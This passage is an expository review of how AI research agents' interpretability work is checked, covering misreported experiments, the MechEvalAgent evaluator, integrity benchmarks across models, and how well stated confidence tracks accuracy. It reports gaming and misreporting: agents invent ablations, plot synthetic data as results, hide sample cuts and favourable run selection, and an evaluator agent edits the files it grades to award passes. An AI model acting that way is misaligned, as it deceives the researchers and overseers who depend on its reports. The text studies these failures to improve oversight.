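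In this case, the agent's evidence prompted the correction. Its experiments did not consistently show the published pattern, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on the 150 texts. They also found that several heads in a circuit for tracking objects in boxes did not consistently do what the published label for their group implied.

### From one model to others

An experiment on a single network provides a sample of only one for conclusions about other networks, however many prompts the agent ran. If each model counts as one test, the formula for twenty tests shows that one success in one randomly chosen model is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95% across models.

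A component in one model also often has no obvious counterpart in another. Head 9 in layer 9 has a known role in GPT-2 small, but head numbering is arbitrary, so the head with the same number in another model has no special connection to it. The agent has to claim that some component in the other model plays a similar role, then find that component and test it.

The IOI task is one of the few for which researchers have published circuits in two models. The circuit in GPT-2 small has 18 heads in six groups, and the one in Pythia-160M has 14 heads in seven. Different teams produced the two analyses, so the numbers may differ because the methods did, and we can't tell from them whether the mechanism carries over. To find out, an agent would have to run the same procedure on both models, and preferably on several copies of one model trained from different random starting weights. Until then,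 the claim that language models do this task with name mover heads is a hypothesis based on a finding about GPT-2 small.

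## Misreported experiments

Misreporting is a mismatch between what an agent ran or found and what it writes in its report, whether intentional or not. If an agent generalizes too far but describes its experiments accurately, readers can correct for it. For example, they can discount a claim about novels if they learn that all twelve prompts were recipes, but not if the agent misstates which prompts it ran.

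### Four kinds of mismatch

| Kind | Example with the fruit neuron | What a checker would find |
|---|---|---|
| Invented experiment | The agent describes an ablation that it never ran | No ablation in the code or logs |
| Undisclosed change | It planned 200 prompts, ran the first 20 and doesn't mention the change | Code that differs from the plan |
| Mislabeled number | It gives the reading for "lemon" as the average over all fruits | A single reading in the log |
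| Contradictory conclusion | It writes "ignores vegetables" | A high reading for "onion" |

One sentence can fit several of these categories. An agent that runs 20 prompts and writes "200 prompts" has misstated its sample size and invented 180 tests. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which proposes a way to audit agent-written papers against their code, lists a similar mixed case, in which an agent's paper names a dataset but its code generates synthetic data or loads only a small part of the real dataset.

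If the report includes a number that contradicts the agent's conclusion, a careful reader can sometimes catch the error from the report alone. Finding the other three kinds of misreporting usually requires checking the plan, the code or the recorded results.

### How MechEvalAgent checks a project

Bai and colleagues built their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, to look for such mismatches in interpretability research, and published their results in February 2026. Of the research agent's 20 projects, ten were attempts to replicate known findings and ten were open-ended investigations, such as one into how a model represents sarcasm. The ten human projects were code repositories that researchers had released with their papers.

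MechEvalAgent applies three groups of checks. The coherence checks test whether the code carried out every step of the plan, whether the conclusions match the recorded results, and whether the author justified the main choices and reported at least one measure of uncertainty. To check reproducibility, MechEvalAgent runs the code block by block. A fresh session then repeats the experiments using the plan and the code but not the report, since a model that knows the expected answer might copy it. Another agent compares the two sets of results and allows a deviation of 5%. The generalizability checks test whether the finding also holds in a new model or on new data. One successful example in up to three attempts is enough to pass, so this is a weak test of how far a finding extends.

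Human experts applied the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them (77%) and reported another 51. Most of those 51 concerned reproducibility and generalizability, the checks that take people longest. Experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on an agent's project and about an hour on a human's.

Many of these failures are not misreporting. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, often because their code crashed. About 80% failed a coherence check, mainly because they gave no error bars or statistical tests. All 20 of the agent's projects had this fault, as did four of the ten human projects.

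Seven of the 30 projects (23.3%) had insufficient justification. With so few projects, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. The figure covers both human and agent projects and counts unexplained design choices as well as unsupported conclusions, so it does not measure how often agents draw false conclusions.

The check closest to misreporting asks whether the conclusions match the recorded results. Its failure rate can be worked out from the published average for the five consistency checks (27.3%) and the rates for the other four:

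5 × 27.3 − 80 − 23.3 − 23.3 − 6.7 ≈ 3.2

Allowing for rounding, this is one project in 30. It must be the replication of the IOI circuit, because a published example shows that project failing this check. The count probably understates the problem, because MechEvalAgent missed at least one mislabeled number and recorded other contradictions under different checks.

### The cases

The agent claimed strong support for its IOI circuit despite a retention of −4.2%. To calculate retention, it measured how much higher the network scores the correct name than the wrong one, then divided the average gap with only the circuit's components by the average gap with the whole model. The negative ratio means that the circuit alone slightly favored the wrong name on average. The agent chose a suitable test and recorded the result, but its conclusion did not follow from that result. It may have remembered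 the conclusion from the published work.

In another project, the agent looked for the circuit that lets a model recognize unanswerable questions. To validate its circuit, the agent compared ablating it with ablating randomly chosen components, and found that ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect. Removing a circuit that matters for a behavior should do much more damage than removing random parts, so this result contradicted the importance that the agent claimed for the circuit. The human expert noted only that the justification was insufficient, while MechEvalAgent found the ratio.

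A third project studied how GPT-2 predicts three-letter acronyms. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit matched the model, but its code had used only the first 20 examples, and the agent didn't mention this in its report. MechEvalAgent repeated the evaluation on the full dataset, as the instructions required, and got 0.72, while the human expert found no problem.

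Using only 20 examples made the circuit look worse, so the agent doesn't seem to have picked them to improve its result. The two values may differ only by chance. If each example contributes one data point, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples is compatible with a true value from about 0.31 to 0.85. The omission is still misleading, because a reader who assumes the agent used the whole dataset will think the figure is much more precise than it is.

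In a project on multilingual instructions, the agent reported that a neuron had an average support value of +0.13 across several tasks, but the number came from the translation task alone. If the neuron had scored zero on three other tasks, the average would have been about 0.03. A human expert caught the error, but MechEvalAgent did not. Rerunning the code would have produced +0.13 again, so a checker has to notice which task the number belongs to.

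Checking the code can also resolve a criticism in the agent's favor. Human experts criticized one project for switching to GPT-2 Medium without explanation. MechEvalAgent found that the code switched models only if the original failed to load.

Human researchers' repositories had similar gaps. One paper on removing concepts from language models reports a probing analysis and a test of robustness to attacks, but MechEvalAgent found no code for either in the repository. Human repositories passed 78.9% of all checks, compared with 75.0% for the agent's replications and 75.7% for its open-ended projects. Missing code is weaker evidence of misreporting by people, because researchers often publish only part of their code and may well have run the experiments. If an agent's complete working directory and log contain no trace of an experiment, the agent almost certainly never ran it.

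### Accounts from practitioners

Goodfire, an interpretability research company, saw comparable behavior in its own agents in 2025. According to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, an agent that can't download a dataset or fix a bug sometimes generates synthetic data and plots the trend it expected to find. If the agent presents the figure as a result instead of labeling it as synthetic, it has gone beyond failing at the task and made up an experiment.

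Goodfire's agents also described weak results in favorable terms. One called an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and whether 0.5 is good depends on how common positive cases are. A program that always answers "yes" scores 0.67 when half of the cases are positive, which is better than 0.5, but only about 0.10 when one case in twenty is positive. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell whether the description is fair.

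In other runs, agents built their write-up around the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result, or accepted 100% accuracy that came from a bug. As a partial remedy, Goodfire has a second model critique the experiment during or after the run. In one example, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code by Claude Sonnet 4. These are anecdotes about 2025 models, without counts, and Goodfire expects many of the problems to disappear as models improve.

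In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an early version of MechEvalAgent, Tan (2025) gives examples of invented or mislabeled tests. Some agents claimed to have run ablation studies that did not appear in their code. Others described a check as causal validation when it involved no intervention. In a task like IOI, an agent's "validation" only checked whether each component of its circuit was on the list of allowed components. Any circuit drawn from that list would pass, including a random one. The code runs without error and prints a success message, so an evaluator who reruns it without reading it will confirm the result.

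Tan worked on the MechEvalAgent study, and the study's research agent ran on Scribe, a notebook tool that Goodfire released, so the three accounts are not fully independent.

### Checking the checker

The 51 additional failures are harder to interpret than the 67 that the experts also found. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times on each project and recorded a failure if it reported one in any run. This method catches more real faults but also produces more false alarms. When they counted only failures that appeared in at least two runs, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%. The experts, who were also co-authors, rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they read only one run per project.

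Some of the disagreement is unrelated to accuracy. MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed in only 30% to 40% of projects about whether code was redundant, because MechEvalAgent flagged copied blocks that the experts accepted.

A more serious problem is that MechEvalAgent itself misreported experiments. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Sometimes it ran selected functions instead of rerunning the exact code, or silently changed the code it had copied. It also tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to avoid giving a fail. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes, which largely stopped the editing. Agents used as checkers need such controls, because a pass has little value if the checker altered the code first.

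Tan said in his talk that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate an evaluator like this one. One approach is to plant errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took 50 claims from each of three research agents, inflated the results in 25 of them, and gave an auditing agent the research records. Because the researchers know which claims they changed, they can count both the errors the auditor misses and the sound claims it rejects. A fuller test would go beyond inflated numbers to include undisclosed changes of sample and correct numbers with the wrong label, which seem harder to catch, judging from MechEvalAgent's record.

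### How often agents misreport

The largest measurement so far comes from the physical and computational sciences. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems proposed by scientists, mostly at US national laboratories. For each problem, each agent had to run experiments and submit a paper with its code and logs. GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times against a list of integrity conditions, such as whether the reported numbers match the logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed at least one condition.

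The last three columns count how many of each agent's 15 submissions had the fault. A submission can appear in several columns.

| Agent's model | Passed every condition | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict records | Claimed work not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
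| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Passing every condition is a strict standard. With about 18 conditions per submission, an agent that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would pass them all in only about 40% of its papers. This explains part of the failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which met about 90% of the conditions. It isn't the main reason the six lowest-ranked agents failed, since they met only 54% to 67%.

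The count also depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again, and it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges gave the OpenAI agents the best results, so the ranking of the developers is somewhat more reliable than the rates. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a 77% rate of mismatches between papers and their records for the coding agent Kimi Code. It also reports that another agent, Codex, often presented its work as a pilot study, which reduced fabrication but limited the evidence.

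In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days on each of two questions from unpublished papers, one of them about how language models represent personas. They read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the tests failed and reported negative results. The original authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, and one criticized a "huge leap" from a few failed signals to the claim that no such signal exists.

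The same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its *Into the Unknown* submissions. This is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found, because they looked for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more compelling, while the integrity check counted any mismatch. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give typical mismatches, such as 400 reported rounds of training where the logs record 320, or ten reported runs where the agent completed nine. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also put their drafts through many rounds of AI review, which may have removed some errors, and two papers are too few to estimate a rate.

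None of these rates applies directly to explanations of neurons and heads. An interpretability agent that describes one component reports far fewer numbers than a full paper does, so it has fewer chances to get one wrong. But it may also write thousands of descriptions, most of which nobody will check. In the benchmark, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic made far fewer of these errors than the other agents. This fits Goodfire's expectation, although the agents also ran in different software.

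### Tracing a number to its source

Searching the agent's files for each reported number would miss most misreported numbers, because they usually appear somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 *Into the Unknown* submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 53 did not come from the experiment that the paper described. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, the researchers estimated this share at 81%.

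Some agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the baseline's result as the new method's. Others reported a single run as the average over several. The +0.13 in the multilingual project is the same kind of error. The patching effect that Haklay and colleagues' agent reported as "ablation" for head 9.9 probably is too.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is much more common than fabrication, but their categories can't fully separate the two. Agents' files contain so many numbers that when the researchers altered reported values, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match one too, and count as misattributed. In one case, a reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The researchers say that such chance matches were few, and the recurring patterns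 suggest that most of the numbers were real results in the wrong place.

To trace numbers automatically, they wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the result files. It then repeats the comparison with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with a slightly different value:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 11

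The program certifies a number only if the words overlap enough and p is at most 0.1, which requires the true value to match better than all ten decoys. For example, one paper gives a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The program certifies this number because the files contain 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and no decoy matches as well. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000. That value appears 24 times in the files, but the program doesn't certify it because the best match is a configuration setting.

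Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 (92%) were correctly attributed. However, it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the uncertified ones in the test samples were also correct. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to look more closely, not evidence of an error. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 95% of the correctly attributed numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7.

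Agents could avoid many of these errors by inserting values into the report directly from labeled result files. For an interpretability agent, each entry would have to record the component, the prompts, the type of intervention and the number of runs. This would not have prevented the error in the IOI project, which was a wrong conclusion based on a correct number.

A program that checks an agent's work can also repeat the agent's mistake. Lee and colleagues describe a project in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its script scheduled each family at only one setting. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the same script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Rerunning the checker would give the same result, and only a comparison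 with the original plan reveals the missing runs.

### Whether intent matters

An agent's intent doesn't affect whether its explanation is true, but it does affect how to prevent misreporting. Better record-keeping will stop an agent from copying the wrong number by accident, but it won't stop one from selecting favorable results on purpose.

Both fabrication and misattribution can be deliberate or accidental, though Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat the first as a question of intent and the second as a question of record-keeping. An agent that reports its best run as the average has misattributed a real number from its own files, and it may have done so deliberately. An agent that invents an ablation may have planned the experiment, lost track of the plan during a long session and later described it as done. *Beyond the Text* gives as an example of an intentional mismatch an agent that makes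 its narrative persuasive without ensuring that it fits the code, but that agent could equally be indifferent to the fit.

The direction of the errors is easier to measure than intent. Careless copying should hurt the agent's claim about as often as it helps. If 18 of 20 errors in an agent's reports favored its conclusions, chance would produce a split at least that favorable only about 0.02% of the time. This would show bias but not intent, because an agent, like a person, may check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones.

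Logs can show what information an agent had when it wrote a sentence. In the IOI project, the −4.2% was in the agent's own recorded results, so missing data can't explain the conclusion. Sometimes an agent writes down its reason, as Goodfire's agents did when they decided to plot an expected trend because they couldn't get the data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it.

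Such statements are good evidence that the information was available to the agent, but weaker evidence of why it acted as it did, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. The absence of such statements is even weaker evidence, because an agent can select results without writing that it is doing so. An agent can also be candid about one point but not the next. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave five agents a partly misleading hint about a simulated physical system. All five rejected the false part based on the evidence, but one then defended its choice of measurement with physics that its own data contradicted.

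## Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

An agent can report every experiment accurately and still be too sure of its conclusion. This overconfidence would do less harm if readers could still use the agent's stated confidence to judge which explanations to trust. Testing whether they can requires many explanations whose correctness is known.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose an agent explains ten planted neurons. It gives 90% confidence to five explanations, four of which are correct, and 50% confidence to the other five, two of which are correct.

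The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. Accuracy is 80% in the 90% bin and 40% in the 50% bin, so the ECE is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

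Brier = (1/n) · Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A correct answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81, and any answer at 50% adds 0.25. The agent's score is (4 · 0.01 + 0.81 + 5 · 0.25) / 10 = 0.21. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

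AUROC = P(c_correct > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_correct = c_wrong)

Pairing each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The correct answer's confidence is higher in 12 pairs, equal in 10 and lower in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 ≈ 0.71. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones, and 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

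The measures can give conflicting results. The table compares this agent with two others that give the same ten explanations but each assign a single confidence value to all ten.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers, 50% on five | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An agent that gets 60% of its answers right and always writes "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers to believe. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) makes the same point about any constant guess. The Brier score penalizes this agent because it measures both calibration and how far accuracy differs between confidence levels. The first agent's score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21, where 0.01 is the calibration error, 0.04 is subtracted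 for separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and 0.24 depends only on overall accuracy. For the constant guess, the first two terms are zero, so its score is 0.24, which is worse because lower Brier scores are better.

Ten answers are far too few for a real evaluation. A perfectly calibrated agent that used the same two confidence levels five times each would still average an ECE of about 0.15 by chance. As Lin and colleagues note, the ECE also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins, and different choices can change which method scores better.

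### The secret-word task

The most detailed calibration study in this area concerns activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. One test in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* (2025) is a version of the game Taboo. A target model is trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it, and the oracle has to name the word from the target's activations.

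The oracle's answer is plain text that doesn't indicate how reliable it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of attaching a confidence to the answer, using four oracles built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

There were 20 secret words, with a separate copy of the target model for each. The researchers sent every copy 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and recorded its activations in one layer at the last ten tokens of the prompt. They then added these activations to the oracle's own internal state at ten placeholder tokens:

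r_new = r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

Here h is the target's activation and r is the oracle's state before the addition. The formula rescales h to the length of r, so only the direction of h carries over. The oracle then answered one of three questions, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Twenty words, 100 prompts and three questions give 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

The oracle receives none of the target's text. Without the activations, its input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. Any accuracy above 5% has to come from the activations. A program can grade every answer exactly.

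### Five ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest method measures confidence by multiplying the probabilities the oracle gave to the tokens in its answer word. If the word consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, the confidence is 0.72. This tends to be too low, because the oracle could have expressed the same answer in other ways, and those take up some of the probability.

For sampled agreement, the oracle answers the same question 20 times, with some randomness controlled by a setting called temperature. The most frequent word becomes the answer, and its share of the 20 responses becomes the confidence. If the oracle answers "moon" 15 times, the confidence is 75%.

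For the written number, the oracle answers first and is then asked, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" Its confidence is the number it writes divided by 100.

Label scoring replaces the free reply with five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high". The researchers read the probability the oracle gives each label, without having it write one, and use, for example, the probability of "very high" as the confidence.

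Forced choice applies the same idea to the answer itself. The researchers insert each of the 20 secret words as the oracle's answer, compute its probability, and rescale the 20 probabilities to add up to 1. The most probable word becomes the answer, and its rescaled probability is the confidence. Of the five methods, only this one needs a list of possible answers.

### What the oracles' confidence was worth

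Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest value among the four oracles.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Sampled agreement (temperature 1) | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Scored labels ("very high") | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

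Forced choice had the best AUROC on every oracle. If an auditor kept only the half of answers with the highest forced-choice confidence, at least nine in ten would be correct. Written numbers had the worst AUROC and the worst ECE on every oracle. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, so its ECE of 0.78 is its error rate. On Qwen3.6-27B, written numbers had an AUROC of 0.40, so they tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

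The 6,000 samples are not independent, because each secret word accounts for 300 of them. Torrielli and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparisons on random resamples of the words, prompts and questions, and the methods ranked in the same order in at least 98% of them. However, all four oracles used the same training recipe. For three of the four, the researchers also picked the layer that gave the highest accuracy. An auditor looking for an unknown secret can't do this, because it requires knowing the answers. On Qwen3.6-27B, reading a different layer cut accuracy from 41% to 6%.

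The sampling temperature has to be tuned before agreement among the oracle's answers can be read as a probability of being correct. On Gemma-2-9B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of sampled agreement fell from 0.61 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.04 at 1.75, although accuracy hardly changed (22% and 20%). At low temperatures the oracle repeats itself whether or not it is right, so 80% agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Torrielli and colleagues chose the temperature at which average agreement equaled accuracy on words with known answers, and five words were enough.

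Rescaling can repair calibration without making the confidence any more informative. When the researchers fitted a correction to half of the Qwen3-8B samples and tested it on the other half, the ECE of the written number dropped from 0.58 to about 0.01. The correction fitted the oracle's overall accuracy, so the result is much like the constant guess of 60%, and no such rescaling can raise the AUROC. The correction also transferred poorly to new words. When fitted to ten words, it left an ECE of 0.22 on the other ten, because some words were much harder than others. Sampled answers from this oracle were right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock".

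### Why the probabilities carry a signal that the number lacks

Label scoring and the written number use nearly the same question, but only label scoring gave a useful signal. The most likely label was "very high" on almost every sample, so an oracle that wrote its label would have given the same reply nearly every time. The useful information was in the probability of that label. If the oracle gave "very high" a probability of 0.95 on one sample and 0.55 on another, it would write "very high" both times, but label scoring would record the two different probabilities.

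Torrielli and colleagues suspect that the constant high numbers arise because chat models tend to state high confidence whatever they are asked. They cite two other studies from 2026 in which the activations of ordinary language models contained information about whether an answer was right, while the written confidence contained almost none. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated written confidence to a small set of components inside the network. Changing the activity of the ten highest-ranked components substantially improved calibration on question-answering datasets.

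A similar loss explains why forced choice was more accurate. In free text, generic words took up the probability that the secret word needed to appear. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 secret words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. On those same samples, it picked the right word 32% to 48% of the time under forced choice. Where none of the 20 sampled answers had mentioned the secret word, it still picked the right one in about a quarter of cases, well above the 5% expected from guessing.

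A weakness of forced choice is that the true word was always on the list. If it were missing, the rescaled probabilities would still add up to 1 and a wrong word would come first, perhaps with high confidence. The method is best suited to narrow questions. For instance, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has an oracle choose between "evaluation" and "deployment" as the situation a model believes it is in, and averages over both orders of the options in case the oracle is biased toward the one it read last.

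### Oracles on less convenient questions

The secret-word game suits oracles well because the researchers trained a single fact into the target. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released Qwen3 oracles on more realistic questions, mostly with Qwen3-32B as the target. Claude Opus, acting as judge, rated 49.4% of the answers in one set as vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model "is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any mathematics problem. When the target was solving a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the target was unsure how many fish were in a pond.

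An oracle can also be right just by recovering nearby text. Much of its training consists of guessing the words near an activation, so it may name "modular arithmetic" as the source of a model's doubt merely because the phrase appeared a few words earlier. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. High confidence in such an answer might be well calibrated and still mislead an auditor who took the answer as a report on the model's reasoning. This can't happen in the secret-word task, because the nearby text never contains the word.

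On three tasks where nearby text could not help, the oracles performed at or near chance. In one, the target changed its answer to please the user, then justified the new answer in its reasoning without mentioning the user. The oracle's AUROC for detecting this was 0.55 to 0.60. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, although Jakkli and colleagues measured that on the probe's training data. In another, the target received a logic or geometry problem that was either complete or missing key information, and the text was identical at the point where the researchers read its activations. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of the complete cases and 57% of the incomplete ones, and it correctly named what was missing in at most one of 54.

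In the third task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. It kept answering "10" or "12", even when the true answer was −8369. If twenty sampled answers had also been mostly "10", a confidence score based on agreement among samples would have been high for the same mistake on every problem. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that the true number may have ranked high among the oracle's alternatives, but they did not check.

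Given four possible reasons why a model was about to reconsider its answer, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the text. This agrees with the later forced-choice results, but the test had only 15 questions, so the scores amount to about ten and seven correct answers.

### From one word to an explanation

Even the favorable results transfer only partly to interpretability agents. An oracle answers one question with a word that a program can check, whereas an agent chooses its own experiments and writes several claims, which may not all be right. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence that "the head finds people's names, ignores repeated ones and copies the rest". The 80% could apply to all three claims together or to the general idea. An evaluator has to know which before counting the explanation as right or wrong.

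Separate confidences for each claim would be easier to grade, but they do not determine the confidence in the whole explanation, because claims about one component are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues show that this remains true even when every separate confidence is perfectly calibrated. For example, if two steps both succeed exactly when the same fair coin lands heads, the right confidence is 50% for each step and for the pair, but multiplying the two confidences gives 25%.

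Evaluators can't always use the better methods, label scoring and forced choice, because both require the model's probabilities. Many agents run on commercial models such as Claude, and access through a chat interface usually doesn't include those probabilities. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) proposes giving a second, open model the same context and the agent's chosen action, then using that model's probabilities as the measure of confidence.

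An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities could use them to score a list of candidate explanations. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) did this for published research. A model received the background to a paper and scored 16 hypotheses one at a time by how predictable their wording was. This picked out the real hypothesis better than asking a model to judge. For circuits, the five role tags in Khan and colleagues' benchmark could serve as the candidates. But a high probability for "aggregator" would not show whether the attention head favors certain positions.

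*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* shows how a score can be reliable about the gist of a description but poor on its details. The systems in this 2026 paper describe an activation in words, and the score measures how well a model can rebuild the activation from the description. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with fluent descriptions of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

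### Confidence stated by agents

The closest evidence on agents comes from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult software tasks to agents running on three models. A second agent on the same model, which could not run the tests, then inspected the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

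| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated good code from bad. Agents that saw only the task, before anyone had written code, had slightly higher AUROCs for all three models (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64). The differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reading a plausible solution may reassure the agent. An interpretability agent that rates its own finished explanation may be reassured in the same way.

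Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents also overstated their chances, though their stated confidence was useful for ranking cases. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. An agent explaining a neuron can test its claim on new prompts, which the code reviewers could not do, so its confidence might be better founded, but these studies don't establish that.

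### Agreement across repeated runs

Measuring agreement across repeated runs needs no access to probabilities, so it is the most practical of the five methods for a commercial agent. A researcher could run an agent ten times on the same component and treat the share of runs that reach the most common explanation as the agent's confidence. Haklay and colleagues ran their agent three times per component to average the scores, but three runs would be too few to measure confidence. The oracles' ECE was 0.22 to 0.31 with three sampled answers and 0.05 to 0.12 with twenty. One reason is that the most common of three answers has a share of at least a third, even if all three differ. The AUROC fell less (0.70 to 0.81 with three answers, compared with 0.75 to 0.88 with twenty), so a few runs may still show which explanations to check first. Ten runs of Haklay and colleagues' agent would take about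 140 tool calls per component.

Agreement between answers is easy to count when each answer is a single word, such as "moon". Two explanations of a neuron will almost never use the same words, so the evaluator has to group them by meaning. Haklay and colleagues' judge did this by matching each explanation to a published description. That works only if suitable descriptions exist, and two explanations matched to the same description may still contradict each other on details.

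Without such a list, a judge could compare explanations in pairs and group two if each implies the other. It would then treat "fires on fruit" and "fires on fruit in recipes" as different, because the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first. A lenient judge would group them and hide the disagreement about scope, much as GPT-4 did with a stated exception in the FIND benchmark.

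Comparing individual claims is more informative. If the agent reports in all ten runs that the neuron responds to fruit, but limits this to recipes in four and mentions citrus in three, the evaluator can assign confidences of 100%, 40% and 30% to the three claims. The evaluator can also have a model read each explanation and predict whether the neuron will fire on a fixed set of new sentences, then count how often the predictions from different explanations match. The set has to include sentences on which these predictions could differ, since "fruit" and "fruit in recipes" lead to identical predictions for every recipe.

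The harder problem is that runs can share a bias. Suppose each run is right 60% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong explanation. If the runs were independent, ten identical answers would be right 98% of the time (odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1). But if 40% of components have starting data that lead every run to the same wrong explanation, all ten runs agree on every component and are right only 60% of the time. Treating that 100% agreement as confidence gives an ECE of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.5.

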